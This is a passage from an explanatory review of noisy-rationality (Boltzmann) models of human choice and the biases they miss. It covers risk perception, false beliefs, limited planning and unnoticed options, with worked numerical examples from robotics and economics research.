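| Value of a minute saved | €0.20 | €0.20 |

The tired group seems to mind both delays and fares half as much. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) warned that many marketing researchers were making this mistake by comparing coefficients from different data sets without allowing for different amounts of noise. The value of a minute can still be compared across groups because it is the ratio of two coefficients, so β cancels.

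Swait and Louviere also proposed a test that runs on ordinary logit software. If two groups differ only in noise, multiplying all of one group's coefficients by a single number gives the other group's coefficients. To find that number, the analyst can multiply every minute and euro in the tired group's data by a trial number, fit one set of coefficients to both groups together, and try other numbers until the fit is as good as possible. Here the best number is 0.5. If the tired group's coefficients had been −0.05 and −0.50 instead, no single number would convert both coefficients, and the analyst would conclude that the groups have different tastes.

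The test needs at least two attributes, because with only one, a single number can always convert one group's coefficient into the other's. Even a good fit doesn't prove that the groups differ in noise. The tired group might instead care half as much about time and money, compared with things the survey left out, such as comfort.

The same ambiguity arises when the amount of noise differs between people. *Extending the Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* lets the amount of noise depend on characteristics of the person. Suppose an analyst used such a model and found more noise in older people's choices between phones. Older people might find the comparisons harder, or they might care less about the differences between the phones.

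A sales forecast is the same whether a person keeps missing the better option or doesn't care which option they get. The difference matters to a robot deciding whether to help, because the person may want help in the first case but doesn't need it in the second.

### β as the robot's confidence

The robot's utility function may also leave something out. Someone who swerves around a coffee spill looks noisy to a robot that can't see the spill, even though the person is neither careless nor indifferent. Fisac and colleagues therefore treated β as the robot's confidence in its own model, rather than as a measure of the person's rationality.

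Their robot assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. After every step the person takes, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose the robot considers only β = 0 and β = 3 and starts out with equal belief in each. The person is 5 metres from the goal and steps sideways around the spill. With the Q-values of the earlier walking example, a sidestep has probability 0.25 at β = 0 and 0.034 at β = 3. The belief in β = 0 becomes

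(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.034) = 0.88

Before the sidestep, the robot assigned a probability of 0.59 to the next step going forward. Now it assigns 0.33, so it has to allow for movement in other directions. If the person walks forward past the spill, the probability it assigns to β = 0 falls to 0.67 after one step and 0.36 after two.

A robot that infers β together with the goal can avoid becoming confident in a goal that explains the person's behaviour poorly. Suppose the person might be heading for a place 5 metres east or one 5 metres north, and takes a step west. Neither goal explains this well, but a step west is less bad for someone going north. A robot with β fixed at 3 would conclude that the person is going north with probability 0.94. A robot that starts with equal belief in β = 0 and β = 3 would put that probability at only 0.53, and its belief in β = 0 would rise to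 0.93, correctly reflecting that neither goal on its list explains the step.

Old evidence could make the robot slow to notice a change. After twenty steps straight towards a goal, the odds for β = 3 over β = 0 would exceed 100 billion to one, and a sidestep would reduce them by a factor of only about seven. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by moving the two probabilities slightly back towards equality between steps. If the robot moves them a tenth of the way, the probability of β = 0 is at least 5% before each step, and one sidestep raises it to at least 28%.

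### Planning with a 1% threshold

The quadcopter uses its beliefs about β to forecast where the person will be. For each β, it starts from the person's current position and applies the Boltzmann probabilities one step at a time. It then averages the forecasts, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that β. When planning its flight, it rejects any point where the probability of a collision at that moment is above 1%. The calculation includes a margin for wind and other disturbances that might push the quadcopter off its planned path.

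The total risk of a flight depends on how the risks at different moments are related. If a flight had 50 moments with a 1% risk each, and these risks were independent, the probability of a collision would be about 40%. Fisac and colleagues considered independence unrealistic because a person's movement is continuous, so someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. They instead estimated the total risk as the highest risk at any single moment, which would be 1% in this example. They acknowledge that this is optimistic, since the true risk can't be lower and may be higher. The threshold therefore doesn't guarantee that a whole flight has a risk below 1%, and they rely on frequent replanning to compensate.

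To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05 and one with β fixed at 10. For a person 5 metres from the goal, β = 0.05 makes a sidestep almost as likely as a step towards the goal, while β = 10 gives it a probability of about 17 in a million.

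When people walked straight to a goal that the robot knew about, all three versions performed similarly. When people had to avoid a spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner, while both fixed versions came closer to the person. In a third setting, people visited two known goals and then walked to one that was missing from the robot's list. The distances were similar, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

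These results favour updating β over fixing it at an extreme value. They don't show how much better updating is than fixing β at a sensible intermediate value, such as 1, which the researchers didn't test. The people in the recordings also couldn't react to the quadcopter.

The robot with β = 0.05 came closer to people than the adaptive robot did, even though its predictions were very uncertain. One possible reason is that a low β predicts aimless wandering. At β = 0, a person who takes ten one-metre steps typically ends up only about 3 metres from where they started, whereas someone walking straight to a destination missing from the robot's model would be 10 metres away. The model gives ten steps in a row to the left a probability of about one in a million, so the robot would treat a spot 10 metres to the left as safe until it detected the person approaching it.

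### Updating a safety guarantee

A robot can avoid this problem by planning for every position the person could reach, instead of averaging over random movements. Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied this idea to self-driving cars. They used a neural network called Trajectron++, which predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as bell curves. The only part of the Boltzmann model they kept is β, which divides the variance of these curves. At the lowest value they allowed, 0.03, the curves are nearly six times as wide as at β = 1.

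The self-driving car takes a range of steering and acceleration from the middle of the curves, works out everywhere the other car could go within three seconds, and stays out of that area. The area changes with β, and recalculating it from scratch would take too long, so Nakamura and Bansal trained another neural network in advance to give the area for any range. Checking for a possible collision takes about 4 milliseconds.

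They tested the method on two recorded traffic scenes in which Trajectron++ made poor predictions. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the rightmost lane, and in the other, a driver fails to yield at a stop sign. The simulated self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second.

| | Warning distance with adaptive β | Warning distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.5 m | 10.5 m |
| Stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.8 m |

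The distances are measured from the stop line. The car needs about 22 metres to stop under maximum braking, so it crashed in both scenes without the adaptive β. With the adaptive β, it stopped safely using less than half of its braking power.

The researchers chose these scenes because they expected the predictor to fail, and they tuned the lowest β by hand to work well in both. The tests therefore don't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. The guarantee also covers only drivers who stay within the assumed range, which contains the central 7.5% of each predicted curve. At the lowest β, the range is wider but contains only about 41% of the original curve. These ranges are less risky than they sound, because the calculation lets the other driver stay at the edge of the range for all three seconds. But a driver who steers more sharply could leave the area that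 the car treats as dangerous.

### What one number can signal

A low β indicates that the model is predicting badly, but not what is wrong with it. Suppose someone is walking to a distant goal, so a sidestep lowers the Q-value by about 1 and a step backwards lowers it by about 2. The person goes forward half the time and left the other half, and never goes right. The value of β that fits these steps best is 1.1, which leads to the following predictions:

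| Step | How often the person takes it | Prediction at β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 50% | 56% |
| Left | 50% | 19% |
| Right | 0% | 19% |
| Backwards | 0% | 6% |

The fitted β correctly reflects that this person is less predictable than someone who walks straight ahead. But a robot that relies on it will leave as much room on the right as on the left, however long it watches. Smoothing makes it even harder to learn from such a pattern. If people swerve around the same spill all day, the robot's confidence in its model drops at each swerve and recovers as the person walks on, and the robot then fails to predict the next person's swerve.

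A drop in β can still prompt the robot to look for a better model. Fisac and colleagues suggest re-estimating the rest of the model when β drops, since doing so continuously may be too slow.

### Noise that depends on the situation

If people are less reliable in some situations than in others, a modeller could make β a function of the state. A cook might move efficiently in an empty kitchen but make more mistakes when a partner is in the way. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposed a model in which the probability of a trajectory is

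P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ_s β(s) r(s))

where the sum runs over the states that the trajectory passes through. Both β(s) and the reward r(s) are weighted sums of features of the state, so the model needs few parameters.

Letting β vary by state makes it even harder to separate from utility, because the two can be confounded in each state. If someone seems not to mind walking through a puddle, β may be low there or the puddle may have little effect on their reward. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who share the same goal, such as players who have all been told to score as many points as possible. The model attributes what they have in common to the reward and their differences to β. This can still fail if everybody makes mistakes in the same place, because the model may treat a shared difficulty as part of the reward.

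The formula can also predict that people will head for the places where they make the most mistakes. Suppose people have to choose between a quiet corridor with a reward of −1 and a crowded one with a reward of −3. With β = 1 in both, they take the crowded corridor with probability 0.12. If people make more mistakes in crowds, a modeller might set β to 0.1 in the crowded corridor. The weighted reward there is then only −0.3, and the probability of choosing it rises to 0.67. This happens because β changes how much the rewards in a state count, rather than how reliably people act there. A modeller could avoid the problem by applying β(s) to the Q-values of the actions available in s.

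Lerner planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, and to check whether it could infer a person's goal from the first 25%, 50% or 75% of their path, but did not complete either experiment. The only result is that, in a simple grid, the method could recover the parameters of simulated people who followed the model, so there is no evidence yet that the model describes real people better than a constant β.

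### Noise that depends on the type of feedback

People may also be more reliable at some ways of teaching a robot than at others. For example, choosing the better of two robot arm movements is often easier than steering the arm through a good one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, estimated separate values of β for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, in which a person decides when to halt the robot.

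They avoided the confounding by adding a calibration phase, in which the robot asks a person to give feedback as though they had a particular reward function. Since the utilities are known, the robot can estimate β from the person's choices. It then uses this β to infer an unknown reward function from new feedback.

In simulations, the robot moved through grids with coloured cells and had to learn the reward for each colour. It first estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each of four known reward functions, then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown one. When the simulated people were very noisy, the robot learned much better with the estimated β than with a default of 1, and nearly as well as with the true value.

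Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person mistakenly picks the worse of two movements whose rewards differ by 1, and the robot is deciding between the true reward function and one with the two values swapped. If the robot assumes β = 1, the mistake favours the wrong reward function by 2.7 to 1. If it assumes β = 5, the mistake favours it by 148 to 1. When β is too low, correct choices also count for less, but the robot can make up for this by asking more questions.

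The paper also includes a proof that underestimating β is safe when people never make mistakes, on the grounds that the true reward function always fits their choices best. But the proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. If a person always takes the better of two routes, a reward function with twice the true difference between them fits those choices better than the true one. With a low β, the robot can therefore still rank the routes correctly, but it may overestimate how much the person cares about the difference.

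The best kind of feedback to ask for also depends on β. A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person chooses from many movements. But a very noisy person will often demonstrate something uninformative, while a comparison lets the robot select two movements that would settle an important question. In the simulations, demonstrations were most informative at high β and comparisons were better at low β, even when both kinds of feedback had the same β.

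Seven people then took part in a study, each giving five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers added slippery controls to make the demonstrations difficult. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request, because assuming β = 1 for both kinds didn't account for comparisons being more reliable.

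In further simulations, estimating β also improved learning from people who consistently focused too much on immediate rewards, but not from people who were consistently too optimistic about what would happen. For the optimists, the best β varied from one reward function to another, so a value estimated in the calibration phase didn't transfer well to a new task. Even when estimating β helped, the robot often did much worse than one given an exact model of the simulated people's errors.

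### When cautious people seem to gamble

Economists found a problem with constant noise when they tried to measure risk aversion. If an analyst adds the same amount of noise to everyone's expected utility, the model can predict that more risk-averse people will choose a gamble more often, when they should choose it less often.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, give the example of a choice between a certain $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. They use a standard formula for the utility of an amount of money m:

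u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

Here ω measures risk aversion. It is 0 for someone who cares only about the average payoff, and at ω = 1 the formula becomes log(m). For a person with ω = 2, for example, the utility of m is −1/m. The gamble's expected utility is

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−1/60) = −0.90

and the utility of $5 is −0.20. The difference is −0.70, so at β = 1 the person takes the gamble with probability 0.33. The same calculation for other values of ω gives:

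| ω | Certain amount as good as the gamble | Utility of the gamble minus utility of $5 | Probability of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $6.90 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | $2.80 | −1.12 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | $1.93 | −1.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | $1.11 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
| 5 | $1.03 | −0.22 | 0.44 |

The gamble is worth barely more than a dollar to the person with ω = 5. Yet the model predicts that this person will choose it over $5 almost half the time, much more often than someone with ω = 0.5.

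This happens because the utility curve flattens as ω increases. At ω = 5, the difference in utility between $1 and any larger amount is less than 0.25. The noise stays the same, so it is much larger than the differences in utility, and choices become almost random. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 100 would leave their preferences unchanged but make the differences in utility 100 times larger compared with the noise. A β shared by people with different values of ω therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

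The anomaly makes risk aversion difficult to estimate. Someone who takes the gamble a quarter of the time could have an ω of about 0.5 or about 1.15. No value of ω fits someone who takes it 5% of the time, because at β = 1 the predicted probability never falls below 0.22. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that the problem affects every pair of gambles where people with low risk aversion prefer one and people with high risk aversion prefer the other. Their proof covers this utility formula and another common one, and it doesn't require Gumbel noise.

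Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, had already identified the problem for a narrower class of gambles. Wilcox also estimated ω and β separately for 53 people who each made 500 choices between gambles. More risk-averse people had higher values of β, by a factor of about 70 for each additional unit of ω. The higher β mostly compensates for their flatter utility curves, since cautious people are unlikely to be so much more rational.

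Wilcox's solution removes the arbitrary units by dividing the difference in expected utility by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes on offer, here $60 and $1. If β is 5 on the new scale, the probability of choosing the gamble is 0.40 at ω = 0.5, 0.03 at ω = 2 and 0.01 at ω = 5. In one well-known set of experimental data, this model predicted choices at least as well as the alternatives. But Apesteguia and Ballester show that the anomaly can return when a pair of gambles has more than three possible outcomes.

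They recommend putting the noise in ω instead. In their alternative, a person's risk aversion varies from choice to choice, and the person always takes the option that is best at that moment. The two options in the example are equally good at ω = 0.19, so the person gambles whenever their momentary risk aversion is below this level. If the variation follows a logistic distribution, which is close to a bell curve, the probability is

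P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(λ(ω − 0.19)))

where ω is now the person's typical risk aversion and a larger λ means less variation. This probability always falls as ω rises. With λ = 2, it is 0.35 at ω = 0.5, 0.03 at ω = 2 and less than one in ten thousand at ω = 5. The model gives up independence across options, because the same momentary change in risk aversion affects the values of both.

Apesteguia and Ballester compared the two models on choices by 253 people in an earlier experiment. The average estimate of ω was 0.66 with noise in the utilities and 0.75 with noise in ω. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, so the standard model appears to underestimate risk aversion most in this group.

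A model that puts all the noise in ω can't explain a simple slip, and neither could the perfect-choice models that roboticists abandoned. No level of risk aversion makes $5 better than $6, so the model gives probability zero to anyone taking the $5. An analyst can fix this by adding a small chance that the person chooses at random, as Wilcox did when estimating β for the 53 people.

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, argue that economists shouldn't always expect more risk-averse people to choose the safer option more often. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome, and one is riskier only because its best outcomes are more spread out. An extremely cautious person cares almost entirely about the worst outcome, so they may be nearly indifferent and choose almost at random. A moderately cautious person has a stronger reason to prefer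 the safer gamble.

This defence doesn't apply to the choice between $5 and the gamble, and Keffert and Schweizer agree that the standard model is flawed there. Their model measures how much money it would take to make the worse option as good as the better one, and adds noise to that amount. They also reanalysed the experiment that Apesteguia and Ballester used. When they assumed the same amount of noise for everyone, the standard model compressed the estimates of individual risk aversion into a narrow range. When they let the amount of noise differ between people, most of the standard model's estimates agreed with those from the alternatives.

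## When errors lean in one direction

No value of β makes a worse option the most likely one, yet people often keep choosing the same worse option. They may misjudge a risk, misunderstand how a machine responds, look only a few steps ahead, or fail to notice an option. A robot that models the cause can sometimes predict the mistake.

### Risk

To model how people misjudge risk, Kwon and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1992. They kept the Boltzmann formula but replaced expected reward with a perceived value computed from distorted rewards and probabilities.

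A person perceives a gain or loss of R as

v(R) = R^α, if R is zero or positive

v(R) = −λ(−R)^η, if R is negative

When α and η are below 1, the difference between $1,000 and $1,010 feels smaller than the difference between $0 and $10. When λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size.

A gain with probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and losses have the same formula with δ in place of γ. Values below 1 give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If a gamble has a single prize, its perceived value is w(p)v(R). If it has several, each prize's weight is w(the chance of that prize or a better one) minus w(the chance of a better one).

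Tversky and Kahneman estimated α and η at 0.88, λ at 2.25, γ at 0.61 and δ at 0.69. With these estimates, a certain $100 has a perceived value of 57.5. An 80% chance of $130 has a perceived value of 44.0, because the model weights the 80% probability as 61%. The model therefore predicts that most people will take the $100.

In one of Kwon and colleagues' studies, a driver is returning a rental car when the traffic light ahead turns yellow. Stopping means a late fee, and running a red light means a $500 ticket. Suppose the fee is $30 and accelerating leads to a ticket 5% of the time. Accelerating then costs $25 on average, so it is the better choice. But with Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values, the driver treats the 5% chance as about 11%. The perceived value is −59 for accelerating and −45 for stopping, so the driver is more likely to stop. This driver would pay a fee of up to about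 $41 to avoid the risk of a ticket.

Thirty people answered versions of this question online. Most chose to stop whether the chance of a red light was 95% or 5%, although accelerating was the better choice at 5%. In other questions, where one option was much better, they chose it 93% of the time. The bias therefore mattered mainly when the options were close.

Both models fitted the answers about equally well at 95%, but prospect theory fitted much better at 5%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers measured each model's accuracy on the same answers they had used to fit it. That favors a model with several extra parameters, even if it would predict new answers no better.

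In another task, a person and a robot arm stacked cups into a tower. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, averaging 21 points. According to a post by the Stanford AI Lab, people preferred the stable tower 84% of the time in preliminary studies. With expected points as utility, the Boltzmann model fits these choices best at β = 0, which treats them as random.

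Ten people then built towers with the real arm, and chose the stable tower in 75% of trials. The robot with the Boltzmann model predicted that they would build the unstable one, so it often reached for the cup they wanted. When the robot used prospect theory instead, the team finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. However, each person built only one test tower with each version of the robot, and the difference in distance (t = 2.24 with 9 degrees of freedom) is just short of significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

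Tversky and Kahneman's parameter values would have led to the wrong prediction here. These values overweight the 20% chance of success, which gives the unstable tower a perceived value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. Their theory fitted the cup-stacking data only because the researchers could adjust its parameters.

A smaller experiment in the same paper was a better test. The researchers fitted the models to each of 17 people's choices in one maze, then used them to predict that person's choices in another. Prospect theory predicted the new choices significantly better. In the second maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, and 15 accepted a lower average reward to avoid a 5% chance of losing 10. A person who overweights small probabilities could make both choices, but someone who always dislikes risk wouldn't make the first, and someone who always likes it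 wouldn't make the second.

Misjudged risks can also distort what a robot learns about a person's values. Suppose someone treats a 5% chance of a collision as 11%. A robot that assumes the person uses the true probability will conclude that they consider collisions more than twice as bad as they do. The robot will then be much too cautious when the chance of a collision is 50%, which the same person would treat as about 45%.

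Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, tested this in simulations of a robot moving among pedestrians. When simulated users followed prospect theory, a robot that modeled their bias learned to choose better actions than one that assumed expected utility. When the users had no such bias, the robot with the simpler expected-utility model did better. The researchers have not yet tested the method with people.

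The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes risk allostasis theory, an alternative to prospect theory for explaining how people drive. In this theory, drivers adjust their behaviour to keep the risk they feel near a target level, without maximising any utility.

### False beliefs about how things work

People can also make consistent mistakes because they have the wrong idea of what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that a person acts nearly optimally for the world as they believe it to be. They use the soft recursion for movement, but with the person's beliefs in place of the true probabilities:

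Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P_believed(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Suppose someone wants a cup on the left but has mixed up the left and right buttons. With β = 3 and a utility difference of 1, they press the button that moves the arm right with probability 0.95. If a robot assumes that they know the controls, and starts undecided between the cup and a bowl on the right, it will assign a probability of 0.95 to their wanting the bowl. Only a negative β would fit this behaviour, but it would also predict that the person tends to choose worse outcomes when they know how the buttons work.

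Reddy and colleagues simulated users in a seven-by-seven grid who had mixed up the four direction buttons. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn their rewards. When the robot first learned what each user believed about the buttons, the same method recovered the rewards accurately.

To learn those beliefs, the robot watched the users attempt tasks with known goals. It needed several tasks because, with only one, it could explain any button press by assuming the person believed that button led straight to the goal. Learning rewards and beliefs together worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

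Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as though they underestimated gravity. The researchers looked for the game physics that would make these actions most sensible, and found a version that ran more slowly than the actual game.

They used this result to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the computer predicted where the player expected the spacecraft to go, then fired the thrusters that would bring it closest to that position under the real physics. Players landed much more often and crashed much less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

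The improvement shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that players held them. Someone who understands gravity but reacts slowly might make the same mistakes. The assistance also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which could make the game easier whatever a player believes. The study did not test slowing the spacecraft alone. The researchers also suggest that people might know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort.

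A person's picture of the world may also be incomplete. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver who decides which objects to pay attention to, then plans as though the others weren't there. A driver who ignores ice may slide into a parked car. A robot that assumes the driver saw the ice would underestimate how much the driver cares about avoiding the car.

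The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers, each with different attention biases, and tried to recover the biases from 125 drives each. They recovered biases about traffic cones, which do little damage when hit, better than biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried such a heavy penalty that even drivers biased against noticing parked cars usually attended to them, so the bias had little effect on their driving.

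### Planning only a few steps ahead

A person may understand a maze but not search far enough ahead to find the best route. Suppose the maze is a straight corridor with a prize worth 1 at the left end and a prize worth 2 at the right end. There is no penalty for walking, but nobody can turn back after choosing a direction. A short planner looks three steps ahead and heads for the best prize within that distance. A noisy planner knows where both prizes are and chooses between them by the Boltzmann formula with β = 3.

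| Starting point | Steps to the small prize | Steps to the large prize | Short planner's probability of going right | Noisy planner's probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |

The short planner is completely predictable. But if a robot watches this person equally often from A and B, the Boltzmann model fits best at β = 0, as though the person didn't care which prize they got. If the robot sees them only at A and doesn't know what the prizes are worth to them, it will conclude that they prefer the small one. It might then fetch the small prize, when telling them what lies to the right would help more.

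Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer how far each person plans along with what they want. In their model, the probability of an action is

P(a | s) = Σ_k P(k) P(a | s, k)

where k is the amount of planning and P(k) describes how often this person plans that much. The calculation is fast because a computer that has searched ten steps ahead has already searched one to nine steps ahead on the way. It can therefore compare all these amounts of planning in a single search.

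They first tested this on simulated people in mazes with five exits, who planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead. The planning model predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model, which is no better than choosing one of four directions at random. The planning model also recovered the planning depths almost perfectly, while the Boltzmann model's estimates of β were about the same for people who looked 1 step ahead and people who looked 20. But we would expect the planning model to do better here, because the simulated people followed it exactly.

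The planning model's advantage almost disappeared with real people. In the game, one player describes a colour so that another can pick it out from three, and the amount of planning is the number of rounds of reasoning a player does about how the other will interpret the words. With separate estimates for each level of skill, the planning model identified the described colour 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With separate estimates for each level of difficulty, the Boltzmann model was right 83.5% of the time and the planning model 82.7%. A model with no such reasoning was right 83.3% of the time.

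When the researchers grouped chess players by rating, the planning model predicted 44.2% of their moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how strongly players relied on their first instinct. The alternative was also a search model, so the result is not evidence against the Boltzmann formula.

The inferred amount of planning was larger for stronger chess players, against stronger opponents, and in games that allowed more time per move. In the colour game, the weakest players seemed to choose words without considering how their partner would interpret them. A robot could use such estimates to decide who needs a hint, even if they hardly improve its predictions.

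### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger bag. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

The harm depends on which options the robot gets wrong. Suppose a person dislikes mud and always takes the least muddy path available. A robot starts out undecided about whether each metre of mud has a reward of −1 or +1 for this person. It uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, but may have the wrong list of paths.

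| Metres of mud on the paths the person can take | Path taken | Paths on the robot's list | Odds with the correct list | The robot's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 5 | 0 | 0, 2 | 199 to 1 for disliking mud | 7 to 1 for disliking mud |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 0, 2, 4 | 2.7 to 1 for disliking mud | 55 to 1 for liking mud |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 2.7 to 1 for disliking mud | 16 to 1 for liking mud |
| 4, 5 | 4 | 0, 2, 4, 5, 8 | 2.7 to 1 for disliking mud | 1.1 to 1 for liking mud |

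In the first row, the dry path is open to the person, and the incomplete list only makes the robot less confident. In the second, the person can't take the dry path, perhaps because of a locked gate that the robot doesn't know about. The path they take is the muddiest on the robot's list, so they appear to be looking for mud. Adding muddier paths to the list reduces the error, because the person then seems to have avoided those.

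Freedman and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations where a robot crossed a grid containing lava. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the person's true options. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

| The person's options and the robot's list | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Best path on both, robot's list too short | 0.04 |
| Best path on both, robot's list too long | −0.04 |
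| Best path on both, each includes paths the other lacks | −0.001 |
| Best path only on the robot's list, which includes all the person's options | 0.23 |
| Best path only on the robot's list, which lacks some of the person's options | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every case, so the wrong list usually didn't change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few very bad trials, the worst with a regret of about 25. Each row has only 24 trials, so these averages are rough estimates, but the mud example shows why the last case can be so harmful.

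They also proved that the average regret is zero if the person would make the same choice with either set of options, and if swapping the person's set with the robot's gives a pair that is just as likely. For every case in which the wrong set hurts the robot, there is then an equally likely case in which it helps by the same amount. Designers' mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. For example, designers may forget about locked gates more often than they imagine gates that don't exist.

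One realistic bias did considerable harm. A simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, perhaps because the word "goal" suggests a place to stop. This ruled out a path that avoided the lava altogether, so the person demonstrated a long path through some of it. The robot interpreted this as a rejection of the safer path and had a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list of possible choices, because leaving out the person's real options can be very harmful. Their simulations don't show that a long list is always safe, and in the mud example even the longest list still leads to a slightly wrong conclusion. The robot could also ask whether the person knew about the better path.

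### People who are still learning what they like

A person's errors may lean in one direction at first and then fade. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. A recommendation system that assumes all these choices reflect a fixed taste will learn the wrong preferences from the early ones.

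One way to model such a person is to assume that they choose by the Boltzmann formula, using their own estimates of the utilities, and that these estimates approach the truth over time. The system can then infer the utilities from how often the person has chosen each option:

estimated u_i = (1/β) log(share of choices that went to i) + constant

Suppose thrillers are truly worth 1 more than comedies to someone with β = 1, but for their first 20 films this person expects comedies to be worth 1 more. After that, they know their own taste. If the number of thrillers they choose matches the average, the system will estimate the advantage of thrillers as −1 after 20 films, 0.57 after 100 and 0.95 after 1,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that the average error shrinks in this way if the system knows β and the person has tried every option. The guarantee is weaker if the person rarely chooses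 some options.

They also studied a case where the system knows less about the learner. The learner may choose in any way, as long as the average reward they lose by not always taking the best option approaches zero. Such a learner eventually takes the best option nearly all the time, so the system can do almost as well by recommending the learner's last choice.

But if someone always watches thrillers, the system may never learn how much they value other genres. They may dislike all the others or like them all equally, and seeing the same choice again won't show which. This matters if the cinema stops showing thrillers. The noise in the Boltzmann model avoids the problem because people sometimes choose their second favourite, and how often they do shows how much they like it.

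These results are mathematical, and the researchers did not test them on people. Real learners may also stop exploring too soon and never discover what they like best, which violates the assumptions of both models.

### The risk of overfitting

Each of these models adds parameters to the Boltzmann formula. A model with enough parameters can overfit, matching chance patterns in the data and then predicting new choices badly. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this risk and point out that they fitted both of their models to the same amount of data. That makes the comparison fair in one sense, but the more flexible model could still overfit. Their maze experiment addresses the risk better because it tested the models on new choices.

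*Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for the objection. Ten people held the handle of a robot that would either help them reach a target or push them to the left. A screen showed the probability of a push, from 10% to 90%, and participants could brace against the push in advance. Five people nearly always braced, and the other five braced more often as the probability rose. One participant explained that they trusted themselves more than the robot.

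The researchers fitted both prospect theory and logistic regression to each person's choices. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve relating the probability of bracing to the probability of a push. The two models fitted about equally well, although prospect theory had four parameters per person and logistic regression had only two. Prospect theory's estimates of how people distort probabilities also changed considerably when the fitting started from different values.

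In this task, the simpler curve is essentially the Boltzmann model with undistorted probabilities. If success is worth 1, failure is worth −1 and bracing takes effort worth C, then bracing has an advantage of 2p − C, where p is the probability of a push. The Boltzmann formula gives

P(brace) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2p − C)))

which is a logistic curve in p. A personal cost of effort can therefore explain most of the differences between participants without any distortion of probability. The people who always braced would be a serious problem for a model that gave everyone the same C, but not for one that let C vary.

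Richer models are easier to justify when the modeller can estimate the bias separately from the goal, since behaviour alone is often not enough to distinguish the two. Reddy and colleagues did this by giving people known landing sites. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a system to infer rewards directly from flawed behaviour, without choosing a particular bias in advance. This approach can in principle handle several kinds of error at once, but it requires training examples with known true rewards.

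## What a wrong choice model does to inferred goals

A robot that watched someone for long enough might learn to predict everything they do, but it still wouldn't know which of their actions were mistakes. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann make this argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. All the person's biases belong to the planner. The robot sees only the behaviour, which many combinations of reward function and planner can produce.

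### One behaviour, three explanations

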